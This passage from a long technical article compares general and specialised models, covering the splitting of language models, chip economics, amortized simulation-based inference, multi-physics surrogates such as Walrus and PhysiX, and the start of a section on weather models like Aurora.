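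A developer can enlarge the general model so that it handles more tasks, but this raises c_g. The two mixture-of-experts papers propose building the model from many sub-networks and running only some of them for each query, so that it can grow without a matching rise in running costs. Users still deal with one model, but much of the specialisation remains in its sub-networks.

### Training together, then splitting

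A developer can also train one model and then split it into specialists. In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) sorted web text into 16 topics and trained a language model on all of it. They then made 16 copies and continued training each on a single topic. If the shared stage uses D tokens (words or parts of words) and each copy uses D′ more, the total for K copies is D + K × D′ tokens, which has the same form as F_g + K × a.

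With a fixed total number of training tokens, splitting into specialised models becomes better than continuing shared training when a token from a topic's own text improves predictions on that topic more than 16 times as much as a token of mixed text does. The threshold is 16 because shared training helps all 16 topics at once, while specialised training helps only one.

For a model with 1.3 billion parameters and a budget of 720 billion tokens, Seto and colleagues estimated that the shared stage should use 340 billion. On five specialised collections of text, such as legal opinions and computer code, the split models had an average perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) 9.3% lower than that of a single model trained with the whole budget. Splitting also reduced the computation needed for each query. Sixteen models of 2.7 billion parameters, only one of which runs for each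 query, scored 0.6% higher on question answering than a single model of 6.7 billion trained with the same amount of computation. However, the operator must store all 16, and keeping only two per task lowered accuracy by about 1%.

Larger models needed more shared training before it was worth splitting them into specialised models. All the models in the study were small by current standards, so the best point to split a leading model may come much later in training, or beyond its developer's budget.

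The study also isolated the effects of overlap and capacity by training a small network to memorise two phone books of 80,000 random entries each. When the books were identical, more shared training was always better. When they had half their entries or none in common, and the training budget was limited, accuracy was highest with 20–40% of training shared. Accuracy fell with more sharing because one network could not memorise both books.

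### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

Under the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in 1996, all learning methods have the same expected error on inputs outside their training data when that error is averaged over every possible relation between inputs and answers. People sometimes cite the theorem as proof that general models must lose to specialised ones, but an average on which all methods tie doesn't show that.

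For example, suppose the task is to label items yes or no, and every possible labelling is equally likely. Exactly half of the labellings that agree with the training data give a new item a yes, so any method will label that item correctly half the time.

The theorem rules out a learning method that is best on every conceivable task. It also means that a general model needs tasks that share some structure. If tasks were drawn evenly from all possible ones, earlier training would not help with a new task, so a would be as large as F_s and K* would be infinite.

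But the same theorem applies to specialists. Averaged over all possible tasks, their training would be no better than guessing. Engineers also don't face all possible tasks, most of which have no pattern. The air flow around a wing usually changes only a little when the shape does, and the same laws of motion apply to the air around a car. The theorem doesn't predict how much this common structure can save, so researchers have to measure it.

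### The same choice in computer chips

General and specialised computer chips have competed for longer. A universal processor can run any program, while a specialised chip handles fewer kinds of calculation but does them faster or with less energy. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) models when a specialised chip is worth its fixed cost. It estimates that cost at about $30 million with older manufacturing technology or $80 million with the newest. Making each chip then costs roughly $50.

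A specialised chip with few buyers is expensive, because each buyer pays a large share of the fixed cost. For the same money, a buyer could get a series of universal chips over T years, each faster than the last. The specialised chip is the better purchase if it does more computation in total over those years, which requires

P_s / P_u ≥ (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

Here P_s / P_u is the specialised chip's initial speed advantage, and r is the yearly growth rate of universal chips' performance per dollar, compounded continuously. Selling more specialised chips lowers their price, which shortens T and makes the condition easier to meet. Thompson and Spanuth calculated the number of chips needed at two rates of improvement.

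| Speed advantage of the specialised chip | Universal chips improve 48% a year (2000–2004) | Universal chips improve 8% a year (2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 83,000 chips | 15,000 chips |
| 10-fold | 167,000 chips | 27,000 chips |
| 2-fold | 1,000,000 chips | 81,000 chips |

The lower figures are probably too favourable to specialised chips. At 27,000 chips, the formula gives a T of about 46 years, far longer than people usually keep a processor. The calculation also leaves out software. At an estimated $11 per line, rewriting a 100,000-line program for a new chip adds about $1 million to the fixed cost, and rewriting Microsoft Office would add about $500 million.

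As with V*, specialisation pays above a certain volume. But the chip model also accounts for continued improvement in the general product, which the formula for K* leaves out. A company that trains a specialised model today must recover the cost before a better general model overtakes it. The faster general models improve, the stronger the case for waiting for the next one instead of training a specialist.

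Thompson and Spanuth also describe how specialisation can reinforce itself. When the heaviest users move to their own chips, fewer buyers remain to finance improvements to universal chips. Universal chips then improve more slowly, which leads more users to switch. Applications too small to justify a chip of their own stay on universal chips, in what Thompson and Spanuth call the "slow lane".

The example with 300 tasks shows how this could happen to a general model. Suppose its developer recovers the 10,000 GPU-hours of training through an equal charge on every query. The charge is about 0.01 GPU-hours per query while all 300 tasks use the model, and rises to 0.34 when the 10 frequent tasks leave. A rare task would still cost about 45 GPU-hours in all, less than half the price of a specialist. The general model therefore stays in use in this case, but its developer has less money for a successor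 if it cannot raise its charges further.

Specialised chips can also help general models. A general model's queries from all its tasks count toward the volume that justifies such a chip, while a specialist has queries from only one task. OpenAI now has its own chip for running models (Shilov, 2026, *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*). DeepSeek is at an early stage of designing one, though analysts warn that the large upfront investment is a risk (Chen, 2026, *Why Chinese AI labs like DeepSeek and Zhipu are looking beyond models*).

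The company Taalas has built a chip that runs only one language model, Llama 3.1 8B. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, its founder Ljubisa Bajic reports that the chip is nearly ten times as fast as the best alternative and uses a tenth of the power, though the compression it requires makes the model's answers somewhat worse. The first product cost $30 million to develop, and Taalas needs two months to turn a new model into a chip. If a chip like this cut c_g tenfold in the example, the general model would cost no more to run than a specialist on ordinary hardware, and V* would disappear. But the owner would need a new chip each time they switched to a better model.

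### Who pays for the general model

A company that builds a general model for its own use can count only its own tasks toward K. A developer that sells access to its model can count all its customers' tasks, and it recovers F_g through its prices. A general model can therefore be worth building even if each customer has far fewer than K* tasks.

When a developer releases a general model openly, users don't have to spend F_g themselves. A user with a single task therefore compares a + V × c_g with F_s + V × c_s, and the general model is the better choice whenever V is below V*. In the example, a user with 1,000 queries would spend 20 GPU-hours with the general model instead of 101 with a specialised one.

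Someone still has to pay the fixed cost. Liu and colleagues released Tadpole's weights openly. They acknowledge graphics processors from Nvidia and support from publicly funded German and European supercomputing centres, so taxpayers paid part of F_g. Meta paid to train Llama, and Taalas built a product on it partly because it was openly available.

Open release lowers the cost to each user but not the total cost. Training the model still saves resources overall only if users' combined savings exceed F_g. A developer that gives its model away cannot recover F_g from users directly, so it needs public funding or some other benefit, such as sales of a related product.

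## When is it better to work on one query than to prepare for all of them?

Engineers train a surrogate before its queries arrive, so they have to spread the training simulations over everything they might later ask. They could instead wait for a query and put all the effort into that one. Researchers can compare the two approaches closely in simulation-based inference, where both can use the same simulator and the same kind of neural network.

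Simulation-based inference works backwards from data to the hidden parameters of a simulator. For example, a simulator can compute the gravitational wave that detectors would record from the masses of two colliding black holes. Astronomers have the recorded wave and want the masses. The recording contains random noise, and different parameters can produce the same data, so the answer to a query is a probability distribution over the parameters, called the posterior.

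### Preparing for every observation

Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, explain the method with a thrown ball. Their simulator takes the angle of the throw, adds a random tailwind and some measurement error, and returns the distance. A query is a measured distance, such as 13 metres, and the task is to find the angles that could have produced it. Neural posterior estimation does this in four steps:

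1. Draw 1,000 angles from the prior, a distribution that describes which angles are plausible before anyone measures a throw.
2. Run the simulator once for each angle, which gives 1,000 pairs of angle and distance.
3. Train a network that takes a distance and returns a distribution over angles.
4. Give the network the measured distance.

Training minimises the average of −log *q*(*θ* | *x*) over the simulated pairs, where *θ* is the angle, *x* is the distance, and *q* is the probability density the network assigns to that angle given that distance. The average is low when the network assigns high density to the angles that produced each distance. With unlimited simulations and perfect training, *q* would equal the true posterior. For 13 metres the posterior has two peaks, because a low throw and a high throw can both land there while a throw at an intermediate angle goes further.

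The fourth step takes milliseconds and needs no new simulations or training, so the same network can also answer for 15 or 16 metres. Reusing a trained network in this way is called amortized inference. Deistler and colleagues also trained a network on 75,000 simulated black-hole signals. It could then infer the masses from a new simulated signal within milliseconds, which would let astronomers analyse gravitational waves in real time.

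### Concentrating on one observation

If the only measurement is 13 metres, simulated throws that land far from there contribute little. Sequential inference starts with a round of simulations whose parameters are drawn from the prior, then uses the network's first estimate of the posterior to choose parameters for the next round. The researcher retrains the network on the combined data and repeats this until the estimate stops changing or the budget runs out.

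According to Deistler and colleagues, running simulations in rounds that focus on one observation can cut the number of simulations by a factor of ten or more, particularly when the prior is much broader than the posterior. The final network is specialised for that observation, so a new observation requires retraining. The first round also has to be large enough, because if it gives a poor estimate, later rounds may concentrate on the wrong parameters and never recover.

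In an early benchmark, *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference*, Lueckmann, Boelts and colleagues (2021) measured the savings on ten tasks for which they could compute accurate reference posteriors, including models of an epidemic and of interacting species. They ran each method on ten observations per task, with 1,000 to 100,000 simulations for each observation. They scored each method by training a classifier to tell its samples from samples of the reference posterior. If a method were perfect, the classifier's accuracy would be 50%.

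In the benchmark, sequential methods generally beat their amortized counterparts when both used the same number of simulations. The difference was small on simple tasks and large on most others, though the sequential methods showed diminishing returns at larger simulation budgets and took the longest to run. On several tasks, no method came close to the reference posterior. The benchmark compared methods one observation at a time, so it did not measure the benefit of reusing an amortized network across observations.

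### When each option is cheaper

Suppose amortized inference needs S_a simulations in total, while sequential inference needs S_s for each observation. For R observations, the sequential method uses fewer simulations when

R < S_a / S_s

If concentrating on one observation cuts the number of simulations tenfold, the two options need the same number of simulations at ten observations. This is the break-even point N* again, with S_a as the number of simulations run once up front and S_s as the number run for each observation separately. Training time follows the same pattern because, as Arruda, Bracher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference*, the sequential method retrains for every observation.

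Adaptive effort therefore works better when there are few queries, because it can ignore most of the query space, but broad preparation works better when there are many, because they can all reuse it. The same trade-off applies to an AI agent that chooses each step in light of the last. The number of queries at which preparation becomes better also depends on how broad the preparation has to be. A wider prior raises S_a, because amortized inference then runs more simulations on parameters that no real observation will require.

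Recent advice largely follows this arithmetic. Deistler and colleagues recommend amortized methods when there are many observations or when answers are needed quickly. They suggest considering sequential methods for one or a few observations if simulations are slow, for example if each takes minutes or hours. Arruda and colleagues note that simulations in cognitive science can be fast enough to generate without limit during training, while one accurate simulation in fluid dynamics can take several days.

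A researcher with few simulations may also get better results by using a general model pretrained on tables of data, such as TabPFN, as the inference network. The model's developers have already done part of the preparation by pretraining it.

### Checking the answers

The simulation counts above don't include the computation needed to check whether a method can be trusted. A posterior describes uncertainty, for instance by giving a region that has a 90% probability of containing the true parameters. Scientists can't check this probability directly on a real observation because they don't know the true parameters. Instead, they can draw parameters from the prior, simulate data from them and run the inference method on the result. Over many such tests, the 90% regions should contain the true parameters about 90% of the time. If they do so less often, the method is overconfident.

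Checking inference on simulated test cases requires few extra simulations with an amortized network, because each case takes one simulation to create and none to answer. A sequential method must repeat its whole procedure for every case. Suppose amortized inference needs 100,000 simulations and sequential inference needs 10,000 per observation. For a single real observation without a check, the sequential method uses a tenth as many simulations. With a check on 300 test cases, the amortized method uses 100,300 simulations and the sequential method uses about 3 million.

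A scientist with one observation may thus still have hundreds of queries, which is why Arruda and colleagues say that amortized inference may be preferable even for a small number of observations. Thiele (2026), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, reaches a similar conclusion for many problems in cosmology. Sequential methods do best when the data narrow the prior dramatically, but Thiele expects more modest gains from them in these problems and would rather keep the checks that amortized inference allows.

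In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) ran the check on both kinds of method, using seven problems and allowing from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. They tested amortized methods on at least 5,000 cases. For non-amortized methods, they repeated the whole inference on 300. Evaluating an amortized method took about 200 CPU-days on average, compared with 2,800 for a non-amortized one. They could not check the non-amortized methods on the astronomy problems because the simulators needed too much computation.

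Every method that Hermans and colleagues tested was overconfident on at least one problem. The overconfidence was worst in non-amortized methods with few simulations, which is the situation sequential methods are meant for. They suggest that sequential methods can reinforce their own mistakes. If an early round wrongly rules out some parameter values, later rounds run few simulations there, so the network gets little data that could correct the mistake. A scientist who relied on the result might then reject a true theory.

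Larger simulation budgets did not guarantee reliable posteriors, but averaging the posteriors of five networks trained on the same simulations consistently reduced overconfidence. Deistler and colleagues saw the same effect in a 31-parameter model of a crab's nerve cells. Even after three million simulations, the individual networks were slightly overconfident, while the average of five was well calibrated. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) develops training methods that favour overly wide posteriors over overly narrow ones, including one that can work with few simulations.

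Passing the check is still weak evidence about any one answer, because the check averages over many observations. A method that ignored the data and always returned the prior would pass. For a sequential method, the check also tests only the procedure, because the network that the scientist finally uses is trained on an observation that was not in the test.

### The amortization gap

An amortized network can also be less accurate than a separate fit to the same data. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) measures this loss in variational autoencoders, which generate data, here images, from a small set of hidden variables. A single network estimates, for each image, a distribution over the hidden variables that could have produced it.

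Cremer and colleagues split the error in these estimates into two parts. The approximation gap arises because the chosen family of distributions, such as bell curves, may not contain the true posterior. The amortization gap arises because the shared network may not find the best member of that family for a particular image. They measured the amortization gap by optimising the distribution separately for each image and comparing the result with the network's output. The gap is 𝓛[*q**] − 𝓛[*q*], where 𝓛 is the score that training maximises, *q* is the network's distribution and *q** is the best one in the family.

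The table gives the share of the total error that was due to amortization.

| Images | Simple family of distributions | Flexible family |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 48% | 49% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 58% | 73% |
| Simplified colour photographs (CIFAR) | 72% | 96% |

All of these images came from the training set, so unfamiliar data did not cause the gap. On the harder datasets, most of the error came from having one network handle every image. Zhou and colleagues found that error rose when they added datasets to a flow model of fixed size, and this may have a similar cause.

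A larger network reduced the gap. With the simple family, the gap fell by 17% on the digits and 27% on the clothing. Changing the network's design can also help. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) shows that when a network summarises a set of *n* data points by averaging their features, part of the amortization gap shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. That part shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*² if the summary also records how the features vary together. Better engineering can therefore reduce part of the amortization gap, though a larger network takes more computation to train and run.

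### Observations unlike the training simulations

A more serious failure can occur when an observation lies outside the range of the training simulations. In the thrown-ball example, a strong gust might carry the ball further than any simulated throw, or someone might throw it backwards. Deistler and colleagues warn that networks can behave erratically in such cases and return posteriors that bear little relation to the true parameters. We therefore can't rely on the network to return a very uncertain posterior, or the posterior for the nearest distance it was trained on.

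The calibration check cannot detect this problem, because its test cases come from the same simulator as the training data. Sequential inference doesn't solve it either, because if no plausible parameters can reproduce the observation, there is no correct region in which to concentrate the simulations. The scientist then has to change the prior or the simulator. A simple precaution is to compare the observation with the training simulations before trusting the network's answer.

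### Starting from the fast answer and refining it

Scientists don't have to choose one approach for every observation. Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, use an amortized network first and spend more computation only where its answer looks unreliable. The conventional method in their study is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which explores possible parameters in many small steps and must start again for each dataset. Their procedure has three steps:

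1. The network returns a posterior. If the dataset is no more unusual than 95% of the training simulations, the procedure accepts the answer.
2. Otherwise, it reweights the network's samples according to how well they explain the data. A diagnostic shows whether the samples were close enough to the true posterior for this to work.
3. If they were not, it runs MCMC, starting from the network's samples.

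Li and colleagues tested this on four problems. The last column below gives N*, calculated from their published times, with training as the fixed time.

| Problem | Datasets | Accepted at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Total time | Estimated time with MCMC alone | Datasets needed to repay training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 523, 357, 87 | 15 minutes | 85 minutes | About 41 |
| Yes-or-no outcomes | 10,000 | 9,519, 425, 56 | 5 minutes | 11.5 hours | About 12 |
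| Perception in mice | 8,526 | 7,213, 1,215, 69 | 37 minutes | 37 hours | About 23 |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 13,498, 827, 554 | 11 hours | 8 days | About 116 |

These break-even points are far below the hundreds of thousands of queries that Zhang and colleagues found for simple fluid equations. Training took between about one and 85 minutes, while MCMC took roughly 4 to 46 seconds per dataset, so each answer saved a substantial fraction of the training time. The counts make the network look slightly better than it is, because the answers accepted at the first step were somewhat less accurate than those from MCMC.

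Li and colleagues also used the extreme-value problem to try the network on unfamiliar data, drawing datasets from a parameter range twice as wide as the one used for training. Nearly half of the datasets failed the first test, and the network's answers were markedly worse for these than for the ones that passed. Reweighting was enough to correct most of them.

Most of the remaining computation went into a few difficult cases. In the study of human decisions, only 675 of the 15,000 datasets reached the third step, but they took 80% of the total time. Even for these datasets, MCMC settled in fewer steps when it started from the network's rejected answers than when it started from random points. The same was true of the extreme-value problem, but on the other two problems the network's answers were no better than random starting points.

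The second and third steps require a formula for the likelihood, the probability of the data given the parameters, which many simulators don't provide. *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-asymptotic Guarantees* (Li and Tang, 2026) proposes two refinements that don't need this formula. The first starts a search from the amortized answer and keeps parameters whose simulations resemble the observation. The second retrains the part of the network that summarises the data, using new simulations similar to the observation. Both run extra simulations for a single query, but they start from what the network has already learned about all the others.

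## Do general physics models beat models trained for one system?

The general models of cars and wings described so far cover many shapes but only one kind of physics, the flow of air. Some researchers train a single network on fluids, sound waves, reacting chemicals and other systems together. They hope it will learn a new system from far fewer simulations than a specialised model needs. The general model does better in most published comparisons, but the specialised models it is compared with are often weak, and pretraining on other physics explains only part of its lead.

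### One network for many kinds of physics

The main example is Walrus, a network with 1.3 billion parameters. Its developers pretrained it on 19 physical scenarios, including ordinary fluids, plasmas and sound waves. Mian, Cranmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in Time*, describe its design and adapt it to a new system. The whole process has four steps:

1. Put every simulation into a common format. A simulation becomes a sequence of frames, and each frame is a grid with one channel of numbers for each quantity, such as pressure. Dividing each channel by its typical size puts very different systems on a similar scale.
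2. Give the network a short history of frames, which shows how the system is changing.
3. Train it to predict the next frame. Walrus predicts the difference between the last frame and the next one.
4. Fine-tune it on simulations of the new system.

To predict further ahead, the user feeds each predicted frame back into the network as input. This is called a rollout.

Other models use variations of this approach. GPhyT, by Wiesner and colleagues, works from a few snapshots of a system. The table gives the sizes of the GPhyT and MORPH versions tested below.

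| Model | Parameters | Pretraining data | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walrus | 1.3 billion | 19 scenarios in two and three dimensions | Predicts the change between frames |
| GPhyT | 385 million | 1.8 terabytes of simulations, including shocks and heat flow | Infers the physics from the input frames |
| PhysiX | 4.5 billion | Eight sets of simulations, after earlier training on videos | Turns frames into tokens and predicts the next token |
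| MORPH | 33 million | Simulations in one, two and three dimensions | Accepts data of any dimension |
| Tadpole | 9 to 152 million | About 200 terabytes, simulated during training | Learns to compress single frames before it learns to predict |

*PhysiX* (Nguyen, Koneru and Grover, 2025) fits eight datasets with different quantities into one format. It reserves a channel for every quantity that appears in any of the datasets and fills the channels for missing quantities with learned values. Each dataset still has its own decoder, which turns tokens back into frames, and its own small network for removing artefacts, so the datasets share only part of the model.

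### How much does other physics help?

Most of these studies measure error relative to how much the field itself varies across the grid:

VRMSE = √(mean squared error / variance of the true field)

A perfect prediction scores 0. A score of 1 is about as bad as predicting the field's average value everywhere.

Nguyen and colleagues compared PhysiX with four kinds of smaller network, training a separate copy of each for every system. PhysiX predicted the next frame best on five of the eight systems. On a shear flow, where layers of fluid slide past each other, its error was 0.070, against 0.808 for the best specialist. On sound waves near a staircase-shaped surface, its error was higher than the best specialist's, at 0.018 against 0.0005. Over longer rollouts, its published errors were lower in 17 of 21 comparisons, though Nguyen and colleagues count 18.

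PhysiX is also much larger than these specialists and started from Cosmos, Nvidia's video model. To isolate the effect of training on several systems, Nguyen and colleagues trained single-system versions with the same size, design and settings. The general version had the lower error in 16 of 22 comparisons. In Zhou and colleagues' study, by contrast, each specialist beat the general model on its own cars or wings. Network size may explain the difference. A network as large as PhysiX may need more data than one system provides, so training on other systems helps it, whereas a smaller network may lack the capacity to learn several systems well.

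A 4.5-billion-parameter network trained on one small dataset may not be the best specialist. On a fluid of self-propelled particles, PhysiX trained only on that system had an error of 0.150. The best small specialist had an error of 0.103, close to the general PhysiX's 0.090.

Nguyen and colleagues also adapted PhysiX to two systems that were not in its training data. They compared the version pretrained on physics with one whose main network started directly from the video model. Physics pretraining lowered the error by 8% at most, and usually by 2–3%. Both versions had much lower rollout errors than the small specialists. On one gas-flow problem, both had an error of 0.188 over frames 2 to 8, compared with 1.02 for the best specialist. Most of this advantage must therefore have come from something other than pretraining the main network on physics, such as its size, design or training on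 videos.

Other models benefit moderately from pretraining when researchers hold the design fixed. Liu and colleagues, who developed Tadpole, trained MORPH and DPOT from scratch on a turbulent flow and compared them with fine-tuned versions of the released models. Pretraining reduced the average error over ten steps by 15% for MORPH and 14% for DPOT.

### A test over longer rollouts

Park, Koric and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Accuracy*, tested whether the advantage of pretrained models survives a long rollout. They trained two networks from scratch, a Fourier neural operator (FNO) and DeepONet, and fine-tuned Walrus, GPhyT, Poseidon and DPOT. The seven test systems were all two-dimensional:

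- flow past a fixed cylinder, a controlled cylinder, an aerofoil and a structure that interacts with the fluid
- reacting chemicals that spread
- an incompressible fluid under varying conditions
- a gas struck by a shock wave.

For most systems, the models trained on 1, 4, 16 or 64 simulations. The maximum was 32 for the interacting structure and 1,024 for the shock problem, which gave 30 combinations of system and data budget. Park and colleagues scored each trained model over a short horizon (frames 10 to 20) and a full horizon, which ran to frame 100, or to frame 55 for the incompressible fluid. The shock simulations were too short for the full-horizon test, so that test covered 24 combinations.

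At least one pretrained model beat both networks trained from scratch in 26 of 30 combinations over the short horizon and 21 of 24 over the full horizon. These counts were the same for all three error measures. Walrus had the lowest VRMSE of all six models in 19 of the 30 short-horizon combinations and 16 of the 24 full-horizon ones.

But the predictions themselves got worse over the full horizon. Error was higher than over the short horizon for 140 of the 144 trained models, with a median ratio of 2.04. The number of models with a VRMSE below 1 fell from 104 to 53. Twelve ended above 10, including a GPhyT model whose error reached about a trillion. Walrus had a median ratio of 2.70. On the interacting structure with 32 training simulations, its error rose from 0.11 to 0.74. That still beat the FNO, which went from 0.38 to 1.17, but 0.74 is far too large for most engineering uses.

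Park and colleagues also ran a pretrained model called VICON without fine-tuning, giving it nine example pairs from the same simulation. Its error was between 0.77 and 0.99 over the short horizon and exceeded 1 on all six systems over the full horizon. VICON is only one fairly small model, but this result suggests that much of a pretrained model's accuracy still comes from fine-tuning.

### Is the best of four a fair opponent for the best of two?

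The headline counts compare the best of four pretrained models with the best of only two baselines. If all six were equally good and luck decided the ranking, a pretrained model would come first two-thirds of the time, or in 20 of the 30 combinations and 16 of the 24. The actual counts are higher, but the pretrained models' advantage is smaller than it first appears. The combinations also aren't independent, because each system appears several times with different amounts of data.

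A stricter test is whether each pretrained model, taken alone, beat both baselines. The table counts how often each did, based on the published errors for the six systems with both horizons. If all the models were equally good, each pretrained model would succeed in 8 of 24 cases on average.

| Pretrained model | Beat both baselines, short horizon | Beat both baselines, full horizon |
|---|---|---|
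| Walrus | 22 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| GPhyT | 21 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| DPOT | 18 of 24 | 12 of 24 |
| Poseidon | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Walrus beat both baselines in all 21 full-horizon combinations where any of the four pretrained models did, so its success does not depend on picking the best of the four each time. But an engineer who chose one of the four at random would have beaten both baselines over the full horizon only about half the time. The benchmark is therefore much stronger evidence for Walrus than for pretraining in general.

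The comparison also cannot show why Walrus did better. Walrus has at least twice as many parameters as any of the others. It is also the only one of the six models whose final version was chosen in training by its performance over several steps rather than one. Park and colleagues did not train Walrus from scratch, so they could not separate the effect of its pretraining from that of its size and design.

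The two baselines are older designs, and a newer specialist might do better. Liu and colleagues tested Swin3D, a network with 50 million parameters trained from scratch, on air flowing close to a surface. Its average error over ten steps was 3.3%, against 3.4% for a fine-tuned Walrus. On a measure more sensitive to small swirls, Swin3D had an error of 3.2% and Walrus 5.0%. Walrus had a lower ordinary error on a second turbulent flow, 13.3% against 15.4% for Swin3D, but that flow was in Walrus's pretraining data.

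### What Tadpole's pretraining buys

Liu and colleagues report that Tadpole's medium model, with 38 million parameters, took 620 GPU-hours to pretrain. Adapting it to predict a turbulent flow took about 120 GPU-hours, while training the same network from scratch took about 110. As in the wing study, adaptation saved no training time, so pretraining is worthwhile only if it improves accuracy or reduces the amount of training data needed.

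Accuracy did improve. For flow near a surface, the 49% reduction in error reported earlier was on a measure sensitive to small swirls, while ordinary error fell by 34%. For turbulence away from any surface, the corresponding reductions were 34% and 18%. These gains depended on Liu and colleagues freezing most of the pretrained weights and adding small trainable parts. When they instead fine-tuned the whole network, ordinary error near the surface was only 7% lower than with training from scratch, and error on the small-swirl measure was higher.

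Liu and colleagues gave both versions the same data, so they didn't measure how many simulations pretraining saves. Raut and colleagues varied the number of simulations in their pickup-truck study, so it is more informative on that point.

Tadpole saves computing time more clearly when the task is to compress and reconstruct frames, as it was in pretraining. On three of four new datasets, the medium model was more accurate without any further training than a network trained from scratch. For a magnetised fluid, its error was 3.4%, compared with 8.2% for the network trained from scratch. Training a specialist for one dataset took about 40 GPU-hours, so pretraining would take about as much computing time as training specialists for 16 such datasets, if an hour on either of the two types of processor involved counts the same. A pretrained model is more likely to save computing time overall when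 it needs little or no adaptation to the new task.

### From simulations to a real flow

Walrus's pretraining data all came from simulators, so laboratory measurements are a harder test. Mian and colleagues used 92 pairs of simulated and real recordings of flow past a cylinder. In the real experiments, cameras tracked small particles carried by the fluid. The researchers fine-tuned Walrus first on the simulations and then on the measurements.

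The second stage failed with Walrus's usual method, which scales each input by the size of its own recent values. The predictions settled into an almost motionless picture with no vortices. Mian and colleagues then scaled all inputs by fixed values calculated from the whole dataset, which worked. After 100 passes through the data, the error over a 60-frame rollout was 0.318 and still falling. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a general model's standard settings will suit real data.

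Adaptation also made Walrus less accurate on datasets from its pretraining. After 20 passes through the simulated cylinder data, its one-step error on one of the wave datasets was about 35 times as high as before, partly because the original error was tiny. The largest absolute increase was on sound waves in a maze, where VRMSE rose from 0.04 to 0.41. On a magnetised fluid, the error rose by only 7%.

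Two properties of the pretrained model and its data accounted for 82% of the variation in absolute forgetting: how much a system changes between frames, and how similar Walrus's internal representation of it is to that of the cylinder flow. Forgetting increased with both. With only ten datasets, though, a formula with two predictors can fit well partly by chance.

The second stage then damaged what Walrus had learned in the first. Rollout error on the simulated cylinder, as a fraction of the size of the true values, rose from 0.045 to 0.377. Mixing 1% of simulated data into the real data kept the error below 0.13. Mian and colleagues tested this only on the cylinder simulations, so such a small share may not be enough to protect the rest of what Walrus had learned.

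Forgetting is mainly a problem for anyone who wants to use one model for every project. Mian and colleagues also did not train a specialised model on the same measurements, so their study does not show how the general model compares with one.

### Engineering design with few examples

Engineers often have to compare products of different shapes using only a few dozen simulations. *PhysicsBench* (Lee, Jeong and Kang, 2026) tested 66 models under these conditions, on products such as wheels, cars and jet-engine brackets. Most tasks had 20 to 200 training examples.

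The best model depended on the amount of data in six of the seven tasks, and no model led in more than one task. Large models often did badly. Lee and colleagues gave a network with 12 million parameters 20 example wheels and used it to predict the mass of others. It predicted the same mass for every wheel, while a version of the same design with 0.8 million parameters learned to tell them apart.

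Pretraining on photographs was an unreliable substitute for engineering data. A U-Net, a common image-processing network, predicted two-dimensional fields well on all four datasets with 7.8 million parameters and no pretraining. A model with 122 million parameters, pretrained to estimate depth in photographs, was the best at estimating depth in pictures of wheels when there were few training examples. But its predictions of fluid pressure in porous ground were far worse than using the average.

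These results are evidence against assuming that bigger or more widely trained models transfer to any task. They are not direct evidence against Walrus or its rivals, because none of the 66 was a multi-physics model. The versions of those models that Park and colleagues tested work on regular grids, while PhysicsBench's three-dimensional tasks represent each product as a cloud of 8,192 points. The wing and truck studies are better evidence for products with varying shapes, because their models were pretrained on related shapes.

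### When the general model won

The general model's advantage was largest when the new system had few training simulations. In the tests by Park and colleagues, Walrus's short-horizon error on the aerofoil was a fifth of the better baseline's after one simulation, and about half after 64. On the fixed cylinder, Walrus had a tenth of the FNO's error with four simulations, but the FNO was ahead with 16. With 64, the FNO's full-horizon error was 0.015, against 0.50 for the best pretrained model. Vortices behind a fixed cylinder form a fairly regular pattern, so 16 simulations may contain most of what a specialised model needs to learn.

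Similarity to the pretraining data also seems to matter. On the shock problem, Walrus lost to the FNO at every data budget, while Poseidon beat both baselines once it had 16 simulations. Poseidon was pretrained mainly on fluid equations, using data from the same collection as the shock simulations. DPOT was the best model of the reacting chemicals over the full horizon with 64 simulations, and its pretraining included data from the collection that supplied those simulations. This overlap helps an engineer whose problem resembles the pretraining data, but it makes the benchmark a weaker test of how well these models handle unfamiliar physics.

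The wins also came after fine-tuning, mostly on regular grids, and were most useful over short horizons. Being more accurate than another network does not guarantee that a model saves anything over running the simulator, as the high break-even counts for Poseidon and HalfWalrus showed. An engineer with a handful of simulations and a problem that fits these conditions has good reason to start from Walrus. With a few dozen simulations, it is worth also training a small specialist, which sometimes wins by a wide margin.

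## Do general models win in weather forecasting and atomic simulation?

Weather forecasting and atomic simulation should suit general models better than a mixture of unrelated fluid and wave problems does, because in each field many users ask different questions about the same physics. City officials need to know about tomorrow's smog and a shipping company about next week's ocean waves, but the same atmosphere drives both. Chemists studying batteries or drugs rely on the same quantum mechanics.

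### How Aurora learns four kinds of forecast

The best-known general weather model is Microsoft's Aurora, which Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*. Its encoder converts each dataset, whatever its variables, heights and grid spacing, into one standard format. Its processor then moves the state of the atmosphere forward, usually by six hours, and its decoder converts the result back. Aurora makes longer forecasts by rollout, as Walrus does.

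The team pretrained Aurora on over a million hours of mostly atmospheric data, including past forecasts, climate simulations and reanalyses, which reconstruct past weather by combining observations with a physical model. Pretraining took about two and a half weeks on 32 GPUs, or roughly 13,400 GPU-hours. The team then fine-tuned Aurora and compared it with the systems that forecasting agencies ran at the time. Two of these, for waves and weather, belong to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which also runs the European Union's air-quality service, CAMS.

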